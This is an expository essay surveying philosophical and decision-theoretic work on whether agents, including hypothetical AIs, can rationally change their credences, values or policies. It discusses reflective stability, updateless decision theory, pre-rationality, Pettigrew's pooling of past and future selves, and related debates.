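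The second axiom, reflective stability, concerns a retiring leader who must choose a successor from several candidates. After the choice, chance selects one of several scenarios, with known probabilities that don't depend on the successor. The successor then picks an action, which leads to a lottery over outcomes. Suppose that, in every scenario, one candidate would produce the same chance of each outcome as the leader would. The axiom then requires the leader's choice to give each outcome the same overall chance as choosing that candidate would.

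The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the leader but require different choices. In the Allais choices from the first section, for example, suppose a leader takes the safe option when tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 and the gamble when those tickets pay nothing.

In one situation, a coin toss decides which of these two problems the successor will face. The first candidate would choose as the leader does, taking the safe option in one problem and the gamble in the other. The second would take the safe option in both.

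In the other situation, the coin toss decides between the problem where tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 and one where every action gives a 34 percent chance of $2,400. If the toss leads to a real choice, the first candidate would take the gamble this time, and the second would take the safe option, as the leader would.

| | $2,500 | $2,400 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, in either situation | 16.5% | 50% | 33.5% |
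| Second candidate, in either situation | 0% | 67% | 33% |

The leader faces the same two lotteries in the same order both times, so the first axiom requires it to respond the same way. But the second axiom requires it to choose the first candidate in one situation and the second in the other. So no agent that makes the Allais choices can satisfy both axioms.

More generally, if an agent passes up a certain shift in the chances of the outcomes in one scenario, it can't pass up exactly the opposite shift in another. The post then shows that all the shifts the agent passes up lie on one side of a flat surface through the origin, much as in the proof of the test for conflicting choices. The direction at right angles to this surface gives each outcome a utility, and the agent always picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. A second set of utilities settles any ties left by the first,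 a third settles any that remain, and so on. Conversely, every agent that chooses in this way is reflectively stable.

The theorem connects two of the four meanings of "inconsistent", because an agent whose choices at a single time don't fit together will, in some situation, replace itself with an agent that chooses differently. But the theorem relies heavily on consequentialism. The leader with the Allais preferences could avoid the trap by picking the candidate that resembles it. It would then care about something other than the lotteries, which consequentialism rules out.

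The theorem also takes the lotteries as given, so the agent has no credences of its own to change, and its successor can't have mistaken ones. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether an agent should adopt new beliefs. It does allow successors that think differently, because a candidate counts as choosing like the leader if it produces the same outcomes. The walker whose credences and utilities changed by state weights would qualify.

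### Editing a policy directly

An agent might avoid the problem of matching its beliefs to its values by leaving both alone and changing one of its choices directly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that can do this. It treats a policy as a table with an entry for each observation. Some of the agent's actions modify the agent itself by setting particular entries in the table.

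Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when it has the opportunity. They regard such trust as a condition of rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to a different theory is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory fails the condition. In Arntzenius's example with two boxes, a causal agent that can modify itself before the predictor acts will become someone who takes only box A, because it expects $9 if it does and $2 if it remains someone who takes both.

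Updateless decision theory is designed to leave an agent with no such reason to change. Its two best-known versions, both due to Dai, differ in how much the agent chooses at once:

- In UDT 1.0, the agent considers one observation at a time. For each observation o, it picks the action a with the highest expected utility given "I do a when I observe o".
- In UDT 1.1, the agent picks the whole table at once, choosing the policy π with the highest expected utility given "I follow π".

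Both versions use the agent's prior credences.

For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need only one main assumption, which they call fairness: the utility of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Suppose a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will press a certain button tomorrow. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and then press the button anyway. In a fair problem, these two policies are equally good. Every policy that involves self-modification can be matched by one that produces the same behaviour without it, so an agent that follows UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

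This result is fairly weak, as Demski and colleagues admit. The agent makes one enormous choice at the start, so it never has to decide whether to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. Realistic agents have to work out what to do as they go along.

### Trusting choices that one cannot predict

An agent that uses UDT 1.0 has to reason about its other choices, and this can lead it to choose badly. In an example from Demski and colleagues, you ask the agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of doing so, tell it that this is its second turn and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to pressing red on its other turn, then pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r). It therefore presses red whenever r is above 2/3, even though it would get more by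 pressing green both times.

Such an agent has a good reason to edit itself. On its first turn, it would like to force the entry for its second turn to be green and then press green. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues also assume that if a policy as a whole is at least as good as the agent's own, each of the policy's actions is also at least as good when the agent considers it alone. With this assumption and fairness, an agent that follows UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the extra assumption is more or less a stipulation that the agent's choices can be trusted, with no explanation of why.

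Their third theorem tries to give the agent a better reason. Each self-modifying action may now change just one entry, which can't be the agent's current one and can't trigger further modifications. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Forcing an entry is worth the same as pretending to force it, given that the entry already has the forced value. (This is a narrower form of fairness.)
2. That can't be worth more than the best possible pair of actions for the two observations.
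3. The agent knows that its later self will use UDT 1.0, and it is certain that the action this selects will also be the later half of the best pair.
4. It expects to do at least as well by relying on that choice as it would if it knew the best pair and carried it out.

The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing the entry, even though it may not know which action its later self will take. The last step is the least plausible. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. A fourth theorem has the same conclusion but slightly different assumptions. One of them is that learning one entry in the table never changes which action is best for another. The button example violates that assumption, because green is the best choice on one turn only if the agent is likely enough to press green on the other.

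Experience also cannot teach an agent everything about such edits, because if an edit changes the agent permanently, the agent will never have seen all the consequences. Demski and colleagues therefore expect even the best theorems of this kind to restrict self-modification in some way.

### One changed choice and the rest of the policy

Editing a single entry changes one choice and leaves every other entry alone, whereas a new credence in floods affects every bet on floods. The edit can still affect how well the other entries work, as in the buttons example. According to Demski and colleagues, this won't happen when the action has a negligible effect both on how likely the agent is to make other observations and on how much utility it expects if it makes them. UDT then recommends the same action as ordinary conditionalization.

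The edited table may also fit no single pair of credences and utilities. Suppose the homeowner edits one entry so that it will sell flood tickets to its neighbour for 6, while still buying them from everyone else for 19. These two trades failed the test for conflicting choices, so no credences can account for both if the homeowner's utilities stay fixed.

Strictly speaking, some pair always fits. Everitt and colleagues observe that, where self-modification is not possible, any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns the maximum value whenever the agent's latest action follows that policy. The homeowner, for example, might simply value doing what its table specifies. Since this works for any table, it is more interesting to ask whether a pair fits when utility depends on things like floods and money.

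If an agent follows UDT 1.1, its prior credences and utilities account for its whole table, because it used them to choose the best one. In a fair problem it never gains from an edit, so it would accept an edit only if the new table were equally good by the same credences and utilities. They therefore account for the new table too. The homeowner's edit fails this test unless it brings some benefit. If the neighbour can predict the homeowner's behaviour and pays it enough for being willing to sell at 6, the table could be the best one overall even though the two trades look foolish together.

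This reassurance no longer holds when someone rewards the agent for its beliefs or desires. The collector who offers you five marbles if you come to want exactly five is rewarding a desire rather than an action. Demski and colleagues would call the problem unfair, just as it is unfair to penalize a program for being written in C++ instead of Python. They think any theorem of this kind needs a fairness assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying the same. That seems right, but the assumption excludes rewards for beliefs and desires, which are among the main reasons anyone has given for wanting to change them.

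### Asking an earlier self about values

An agent that follows UDT asks what it would have wanted before it observed anything, which works well only if its earlier self was a competent judge. Demski and colleagues raise this problem for agents that need time to think. Such an agent's initial credences, before it has worked out their consequences, can be almost anything, so the policies it chose using them would be nearly arbitrary.

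In some versions of UDT, the agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge to choose its policy but keeps its present utility function. It may go back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo finds it suspicious that it would still know what it cares about. Ngo suggests that the earlier self instead choose two rules, one for deriving an action from what the agent later learns and one for deriving a utility function from the same information.

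Ngo first suggested choosing the two rules so that the actions would maximize the utilities, but soon withdrew the idea. This approach would presumably have the same flaw as the hedonistic chess program, since the easiest way to score well would be to choose utilities that any action satisfies. In the revised proposal, the agent also goes back to an earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how its values should develop, and chooses both rules to satisfy them. The earlier self can then tell the later one to change its utility function as well as its actions. Ngo thinks this is no stranger than telling it to change its policy, since people acquire their values through some process anyway.

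One commenter replied that this adds nothing new, because an agent that fixes a rule for working out its values at the start can treat the results as one more observation and apply ordinary UDT. Ngo answered that nobody observes their own utility function directly, so the agent still needs the second rule to specify how experience bears on it. The commenter also doubted that people form values this way, because their concepts and plans develop along with their values. Another commenter pointed out that UDT originally assumed an unchanging set of preferences, separate from what the agent knows. On that view, an agent whose utility function has changed is faulty and should continue to follow the original.

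An agent that tries to satisfy all the values it might have had will also favour those that are easy to satisfy. Ngo illustrates this with two possible worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and one where the reverse is true. In the lollipop world, an agent that wants paperclips meets an agent that wants lollipops. The lollipop agent asks for all the paperclip agent's resources and explains that it had committed to handing over its own if they had been in the paperclip world. Suppose the two worlds were equally likely, and that either agent's resources would make 100 of the easy item or one of the hard one. Before knowing which world it was in, the paperclip agent would have expected to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5 paperclips from the exchange, so under UDT it should hand everything over.

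The commenter took such cases as a sign that maximizing expected value breaks down, while Ngo was willing to accept this one. Neither thought an agent should agree to every deal of this kind. Ngo says it would be absurd to give everything to someone who wants to create pain just because pain is easy to create. An agent could refuse that deal if the earlier preferences it consults include a strong aversion to pain. But the result then depends on how far back it goes, since someone who consults their preferences from age fifteen may approve of a different life from someone who consults theirs from age thirty.

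## Whether past, future and possible selves have to agree

The proposed rules for changing beliefs and values tie an agent's present attitudes or choices to the attitudes of its past, future or possible selves. Conditionalization ties today's credences to yesterday's, Desire Reflection ties today's desires to tomorrow's, and updateless decision theory ties an agent's choice to what it would have wanted in situations that never arose. If attitudes held at different times don't have to agree, an agent can change its beliefs and values however it likes and still be fully rational, as long as it is coherent afterwards.

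### Two shoppers and a bookmaker

In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern quote the 1991 example behind David Christensen's objection to Lewis's betting argument. In the example, Christensen is shopping with his wife. He puts the chance of rain at 25 percent and she puts it at 50 percent. A bookmaker bets $1 against his $3 that it will rain, then finds her in another aisle and bets $2 against her $2 that it won't. Each bet is fair given the credence of the person who accepts it.

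| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen | −$3 | +$1 |
| His wife | +$2 | −$2 |
| Together | −$1 | −$1 |

The couple lose a dollar whatever the weather, just as the walker lost 30 cents by buying a slip in the morning and selling it in the afternoon. Few people would conclude from the couple's loss that spouses have to agree about the weather, so Christensen infers that a sure loss doesn't show that one person's earlier and later credences have to agree either.

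Arguments from accuracy have the same problem. If husband and wife both moved to 37.5 percent, their combined squared penalty would fall by about 0.03 whether or not it rained. That is a reason to compromise only if they care about their combined accuracy, and most people care about their own. Greaves and Wallace's proof avoids this because it compares plans from one self's standpoint at one time. But as Easwaran and Stern point out, it therefore shows only that an agent should *plan* to conditionalize, not that its later self has to carry out the plan.

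### One moment at a time

Hedden builds a general theory on this kind of doubt. On the time-slice view, requirements of rationality apply only to a person at a single moment. What you ought to believe or do depends only on your present mental state, not on what you believed last week.

Hedden defends the view with an account of an agent's options. An option has to be something you can do and believe you can do. You can't now make it true that someone cured cancer two weeks ago, so that isn't an option, however good it would be. Which options you have must also depend only on your beliefs and desires. Hedden concludes that your options are the decisions you can make right now, which excludes any sequence of decisions spread over a day. The walker that bought the slip for 55 cents and later sold it for 25 made two decisions, each reasonable by its attitudes at the time, and never chose to lose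 30 cents.

Self-modification still matters on Hedden's view, because choosing to rewrite oneself is a decision, and a walker that can foresee the dealer can see that the rewrite will lose it money. An agent can therefore still test a change by whether it approves of the change beforehand, since it applies that test at one time. But the view rules out criticizing the rewritten self merely for disagreeing with the earlier one. One could still object that a credence of 0.2 in rain doesn't fit the walker's present evidence, but this requires a stricter standard than coherence, which allows both 0.2 and 0.6.

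### When selves have a reason to agree

Christensen's example seems less convincing if it happens every week. Another philosopher, Rowbottom, doubts that a couple with a joint bank account could rationally go on making such bets when they could talk to each other instead. He discusses large investments with his wife for this reason.

Easwaran and Stern partly agree with both sides. In their version of the shopping trip, the couple are buying tonight's dinner. She expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys meat for a roast. They waste money and may end up with a strawberry cheese roast. Neither was unreasonable alone, but they made a mistake as a couple, because they wanted to eat together and could have talked. If they had merely disagreed about the weather in the car park, with no meal at stake, there would have been nothing to criticize.

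Easwaran and Stern conclude that a group has reason to be coherent when its members share a goal and can coordinate to pursue it. Two politicians who want their party to do well should agree on how likely the stock market is to rise before each stakes the party's popularity on it. Two rival fossil hunters don't need to agree about where a skull belongs, and neither do two mathematicians who each have half of a proof but can't communicate because of the Cold War.

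The same test applies to one person's past and future selves. They usually pass it, because they share most of their goals and can coordinate through memory and intention. This coordination is central to the planning view of agency, which Easwaran and Stern associate with Michael Bratman, among others. On this view, an intention settles a question in advance so that other decisions can build on the answer. If you book a flight for June, you rely on your June self to go to the airport, and that self relies on you to have booked. Someone who reconsidered every decision each morning would get little from planning.

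This is a good reply to Hedden because it explains why people need some stability over time without claiming that every change of mind is irrational. But it gives the later self a reason to keep to the plan only if that self still wants what the plan was for. Easwaran and Stern mention Saul, who set out for Damascus with one set of goals and changed them drastically on the way. Saul might reasonably regard his earlier self as a competitor.

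The result is awkward for self-modification because the more thoroughly an agent changes what it wants, the weaker the demand that it stay consistent with its past. A walker that edits only its credence in rain still shares its earlier self's goals, so it has a reason to agree with that self. An agent that replaces its values completely has much less reason to. Easwaran and Stern accept that the demand comes in degrees, but they leave open whether it still applies to someone who causes the breakdown in coordination. They discuss a drinker who can't remember last night. The later self could do nothing about the memory loss, but the whole series of selves could have coordinated if the earlier one had drunk less.

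They also note that even the views an agent holds at the same time don't always have to agree. David Lewis once believed that the main street in his town ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south and that the two were roughly parallel. This did little harm because he used one belief for walking around town and another for catching trains. The homeowner with separate outlooks for its house and its bets would be equally safe if nobody could sell it a flood ticket.

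### Changing values without being irrational

In 2009 Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, and the economist Robin Hanson argued online about whether changing one's values is irrational. Dai held that it is for an expected utility maximizer, because its decisions at different times will conflict. Hanson answered that such conflicts are "unfortunate, but hardly irrational". This applies Christensen's comparison to values: two people can want different things at the same time without either being irrational, so one person can want different things at different times.

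Hanson treats beliefs differently. Since many pairs of credences and utilities fit the same choices, he distinguishes the two by their roles. Credences are about the world and utilities are about the agent, so if the agent changes and the world doesn't, the change belongs in its utilities. By this standard, the walker was wrong to edit its credence in rain, but it would not have been wrong to come to dislike getting wet.

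Another argument in the discussion was that if you could easily make your future selves share your preferences, and had no objection to doing so, it would be irrational not to. The reply was that a slave owner would also like slaves to share the owner's preferences, and that you shouldn't treat your future selves as slaves. But a slave owner would also want to keep slaves from dying of neglect, and that is no reason to neglect your future selves. A friend is a better comparison. You might refuse to change a friend's preferences, even if it were easy, because doing so would thwart what the friend wants now. Your future selves don't want anything yet, so the comparison works only if the preferences of people who don't yet exist count.

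Dai then argued that even kindness to future selves doesn't justify letting them differ, because some compromise would be better for all of them. For example, suppose a woman of thirty would rather travel than save, and the difference is worth 2 to her. At seventy she will wish she had saved, and the difference will be worth 10. At seventy she will also decide whether a charity or her nephew inherits her money. At thirty she prefers the charity by 10, but at seventy she will prefer her nephew by 2. If each self does as it likes, she travels and the nephew inherits, so each self gets the result worth 2 to it. If both selves follow preferences that weigh their interests equally, she saves and the charity inherits, so each gets the result worth 10.

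The compromise is better for both selves than each acting on its own preferences. But a thirty-year-old who cares only about her present preferences can do better by travelling now and legally committing the money to charity, which is worth 12 to her. And if the inheritance were the only decision, anything better for one self would be worse for the other. It is also hard to say whom the compromise benefits. If she adopts the joint preferences at thirty and keeps them, she will never become the seventy-year-old she was trying to be fair to, who would have preferred the nephew more strongly.

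### Where a prior comes from

The exchange grew out of an earlier argument by Hanson about selves that might have existed but never did. A prior is the credences an agent starts with, before any evidence. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asks how an agent should respond to learning where its prior came from. If you learned that your conviction that fleas sing came only from experimenters altering your brain, you would have good reason to drop it. It might be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister because of a random difference in your genes.

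To make this precise, Hanson imagines a pre-agent that doesn't yet know which prior it or anyone else will receive. Its pre-prior, q, gives probabilities both to ordinary events and to the different ways in which nature might hand out priors. An agent i is pre-rational if, for every event E,

q(E | nature hands out priors p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

In other words, your prior should be the result of updating your pre-prior on everyone's priors, including your own.

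Dai tested the condition on an AI whose prior concerns a single coin toss. Its programmer tosses a second coin to decide whether the AI will start with a credence of 0.6 or 0.4 that the first coin will land heads. For the AI to be pre-rational, its pre-prior must satisfy

q(heads | the AI receives 0.6) = 0.6

q(heads | the AI receives 0.4) = 0.4

But the two coins are independent, so learning which prior the AI received doesn't change the probability that the first coin lands heads. Both left-hand sides therefore equal q(heads), which can't be both 0.6 and 0.4. A pre-prior can fit only if the tosses are correlated under it, for instance because the programmer tends to give the AI the 0.6 prior when the first coin is biased towards heads.

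Hanson uses the condition to argue that people should have the same priors. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. If both are pre-rational, each must think that their own prior would have been different only if the truth had been likely to be different, and that the other's prior carries no further information about the universe once they account for their own. Ordinary genetics gives neither any reason to think this, since it doesn't favour one person's prior over another's. So if they agree about where their priors came from, they should have the same prior.

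Agents that seem to have nothing to correct can also fail the condition. One commenter imagined a lottery whose prize is a kit for building an AI. Riana wins and builds an AI that believes every lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the superstitious Sally had won, her AI would have believed that her next ticket had a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows this but thinks Sally's AI would have been wrong, so Riana's AI isn't pre-rational. Hanson accepted this result. He had mainly wanted to show that people can't knowingly disagree if it is common ground among them that none of them is crazy.

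### Becoming pre-rational

Showing that Dai's AI has a defect does not settle how the AI should repair it. Hanson suggested that it adopt whatever credence its pre-prior implies. But suppose the AI received a prior of 0.6 for heads and, starting from that prior, forms a pre-prior that gives heads a probability of 0.6 whichever prior the programmer handed out. Under Hanson's suggestion, the AI would then keep 0.6. Its pre-prior violates the condition only in the case where the AI would have received 0.4.

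Dai tried to solve this by having the two possible AIs cooperate. They are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done the same. The AI with a credence of 0.6 calculates an expected squared penalty of 0.24 for itself and 0.28 for the AI with a credence of 0.4, which average 0.26. If both moved to 0.5, the average would fall to 0.25. By symmetry, the other AI would also approve of the move. But as with paying the predictor in counterfactual mugging, this gives the AI a reason to move only if it cares about what would have happened had the programmer's coin landed the other way. Riana's AI couldn't make such a deal so easily, because it and Sally's AI aren't mirror images.

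Demski, one of the researchers behind the theorems on trust in the last section, examines the dispute in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. On Demski's diagnosis, Dai is attacking a position that Hanson doesn't quite hold. Dai takes pre-rationality to imply that a rational process must have created the agent. Hanson's view is that you should correct for the irrational influences on your prior once you learn about them. His paper allows for this by adding background information B, such as the rules of inheritance:

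q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, B) = pᵢ(E | B)

Someone who learns that genes for optimism are assigned at random should adjust their optimism towards the average for the species. After that correction, but not before, they have to regard what remains of their prior as tracking the truth.

Demski thinks something is wrong with Dai's AI, even though it breaks no law of probability. If cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's memory, the robot should surely repair its beliefs when it finds evidence of a strike. But Hanson doesn't explain what kind of prior would make the robot do this automatically when it learns B. Demski also wonders why the condition should matter to any actual agent, since nobody has ever had a pre-prior. Hanson replied that finding a route to rationality from any starting point is too hard to do all at once, and that he was only adding one constraint to the list. That is reasonable,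 but it means the condition identifies what is wrong with Dai's AI without showing how to fix it.

### Whether values need a common origin

Dai asked why the condition should apply only to beliefs. If you ought to treat your prior as something you learned about yourself, perhaps you ought to treat your utility function the same way. Learning facts doesn't change what an agent ultimately values, so the pre-agent would keep the same utility function whichever self it turned out to be. Every self you might have been would then need the same values. Dai thought this was absurd and took it as a reason to doubt pre-rationality.

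Hanson agreed that people should consider how they came by their preferences, but he saw no reason why values should match, since he took them to be about the agent and not the world. Similarly, it seems reasonable to Demski to split the difference with someone if your beliefs differ only by genetic chance, but not if your values do. However, Demski finds the line between beliefs and values somewhat fuzzy.

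That line matters because an AI can use state weights to change its credences without changing its bets. The AI that received 0.6 could lower its credence in heads to 0.5 and count everything that happens on heads 1.5 times as much. If it had received 0.4, it could have raised its credence to 0.5 and counted everything on tails 1.5 times as much. Both possible AIs would then share a prior and satisfy pre-rationality, yet each would make the same bets as before. A rule for credences alone therefore doesn't determine any of the AI's bets, so Dai's question about utilities can't be set aside.

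Hanson acknowledges the possibility in a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He answers that calling an event unlikely is different from saying you care less about what happens in it. This answer requires realism about credences. For a constructivist, the AI would have become pre-rational just by describing its preferences differently.

### Pooling the values of several selves

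Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how to decide when a person's selves disagree, rather than whether they have to agree. In one example, Fernando can commit 10 percent of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. In another, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. Either choice would therefore break a rule against doing what she can foresee regretting.

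Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(x), summed over selves

where wᵢ is the weight given to self i. Suppose that giving the money to charity is worth 10 to Fernando now and 2 once he retires, and leaving it to his children is worth 6 now and 10 then.

| Weights | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on the present self, 0.3 on the retired self | 7.6 | 7.2 |
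| 0.3 on the present self, 0.7 on the retired self | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 on each | 6 | 8 |

If Fernando gives the most weight to whichever self is choosing, he will commit the money now and want it back later. He would leave the money to his children and never change his mind if he kept each self's weight fixed over time, as Dai's compromise does. But someone might reasonably care most about the selves closest to the present, in which case the weights would shift over time. A dealer could exploit these shifts, though Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational.

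The proposal also needs a common scale for the utilities of different selves. Doubling both of the retired Fernando's utilities wouldn't change any of his own choices. But on the first set of weights, charity would then score 8.2 and the children 10.2, which would reverse the result. Pettigrew considers several ways of fixing the scale, including the zero-one rule, which gives every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1.

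Pooling can make a harmless rewrite harmful. Suppose the walker is about to rewrite itself by state weights. Its credence in rain will fall from 0.6 to 0.2, but everything in the rain will count six times as much, so a slip that pays $1 if it rains will still be worth 60 cents. If each self consulted only its own values, the two would agree about everything. But if each self averages its utilities with the other's, a dollar counts 3.5 times as much in the rain as in the dry. Before the change, the walker would pay up to 0.6 × 3.5 / (0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4) = 84 cents for the slip. Afterwards, it would sell the slip for anything over 0.2 × 3.5 / (0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8), or about 47 cents. The dealer can therefore profit by selling the walker the slip before the change and buying it back for less afterwards.

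The walker could avoid this by averaging the two selves' expected utilities instead, since both already rank every bet the same way. Pettigrew separately asks whether selves should pool their preferences, their evaluations of options, or their credences and utilities. An agent that changes its credences and utilities together has to answer that question before it knows whether the change is safe.

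### Consistency as a property of the whole package

An essay posted online in July 2026 generalizes this kind of dependence. It separates three questions a decision theory has to answer: how to score a gamble, what to suppose when considering an act (where causal and evidential theories differ), and how choices made before and after new information should fit together. Its central claim is that theorems about consistency hold only for particular combinations of answers.

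The Allais choices are an example. Some theories permit them by giving extra weight to a gamble's worst outcomes. Suppose tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, and an agent that holds the safe option ($2,400 on tickets 1 to 34) pays $1 to swap it for the gamble ($2,500 on tickets 2 to 34). If it is then told that the ticket is among the first 34, it prefers a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 1 in 34 chance of nothing, so it pays another $1 to swap back. Whichever ticket is drawn, the agent ends up with less than if it had never swapped. While it holds the gamble, it would prefer not to be told whether the ticket is among the first 34, even though the information is free.

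An agent with the same attitude to risk can avoid the loss by using McClennen's resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan that looked best at the start. It would not plan to swap twice, because never swapping is better on every ticket. But after the announcement it has to keep the gamble even though it would then prefer the safe option. So this attitude to risk makes an agent exploitable only if the agent also decides afresh at each choice.

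An expected utility maximizer that makes each decision afresh can still keep to its original plan, but only under certain conditions. According to the essay, these include conditionalizing on evidence, chances that don't depend on the plan, and a stable utility function. An agent that edits its values no longer has a stable utility function, so Dai's claim that changing values produces conflict is right if the agent keeps deciding afresh. The claim doesn't follow for an agent that carries out its earlier plans regardless of what it now wants, though that agent has to act against its new values.

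The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends a principle that would rule out much of this freedom. His Single Choice Principle says that when an agent has only one real choice to make, planning to do X at a certain point is rational only if doing X would be rational once the agent gets there. He thinks "What should I do if this happens?" and "This has happened; what should I do?" are the same question. The agent with the tickets violates the principle if it can choose only after the announcement, because it would plan to take the gamble and then prefer the safe option. Weatherson argues that the principle excludes theories that give bad outcomes extra weight.

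The essay denies that these are the same question. Before the announcement, the agent evaluates a gamble on a hundred tickets, and part of the gamble's value lies in tickets that may never come up. Afterwards, the agent evaluates a gamble on 34. Someone who cares about the gamble as a whole can give different answers without contradicting themselves. Weatherson himself grants that violating the principle doesn't expose anyone to a sure loss, since an agent with a single choice can't make a series of bad trades. But anyone who gives different answers still has to explain why the tickets that didn't come up should matter.

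The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examines a related principle for a series of choices between which the agent learns nothing relevant. The principle is that if a plan is choosable, meaning it would be rational to pick it from all the possible plans, then it is also implementable, meaning it would be rational to carry out each step when the time comes. An agent whose tastes will change can easily break this principle. For example, it might plan on Monday to save its money until Friday, but on Wednesday come to prefer spending it.

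That failure comes from the change in the agent's values, not from attitudes to risk or possibilities that didn't come about. The questions on Monday and Wednesday are about the same money and the same options, but Weatherson's reason for treating them as one doesn't apply, because the agent answers them with different values. Anyone arguing that the Wednesday self must keep to the plan would first have to show that it is bound by values it no longer has.
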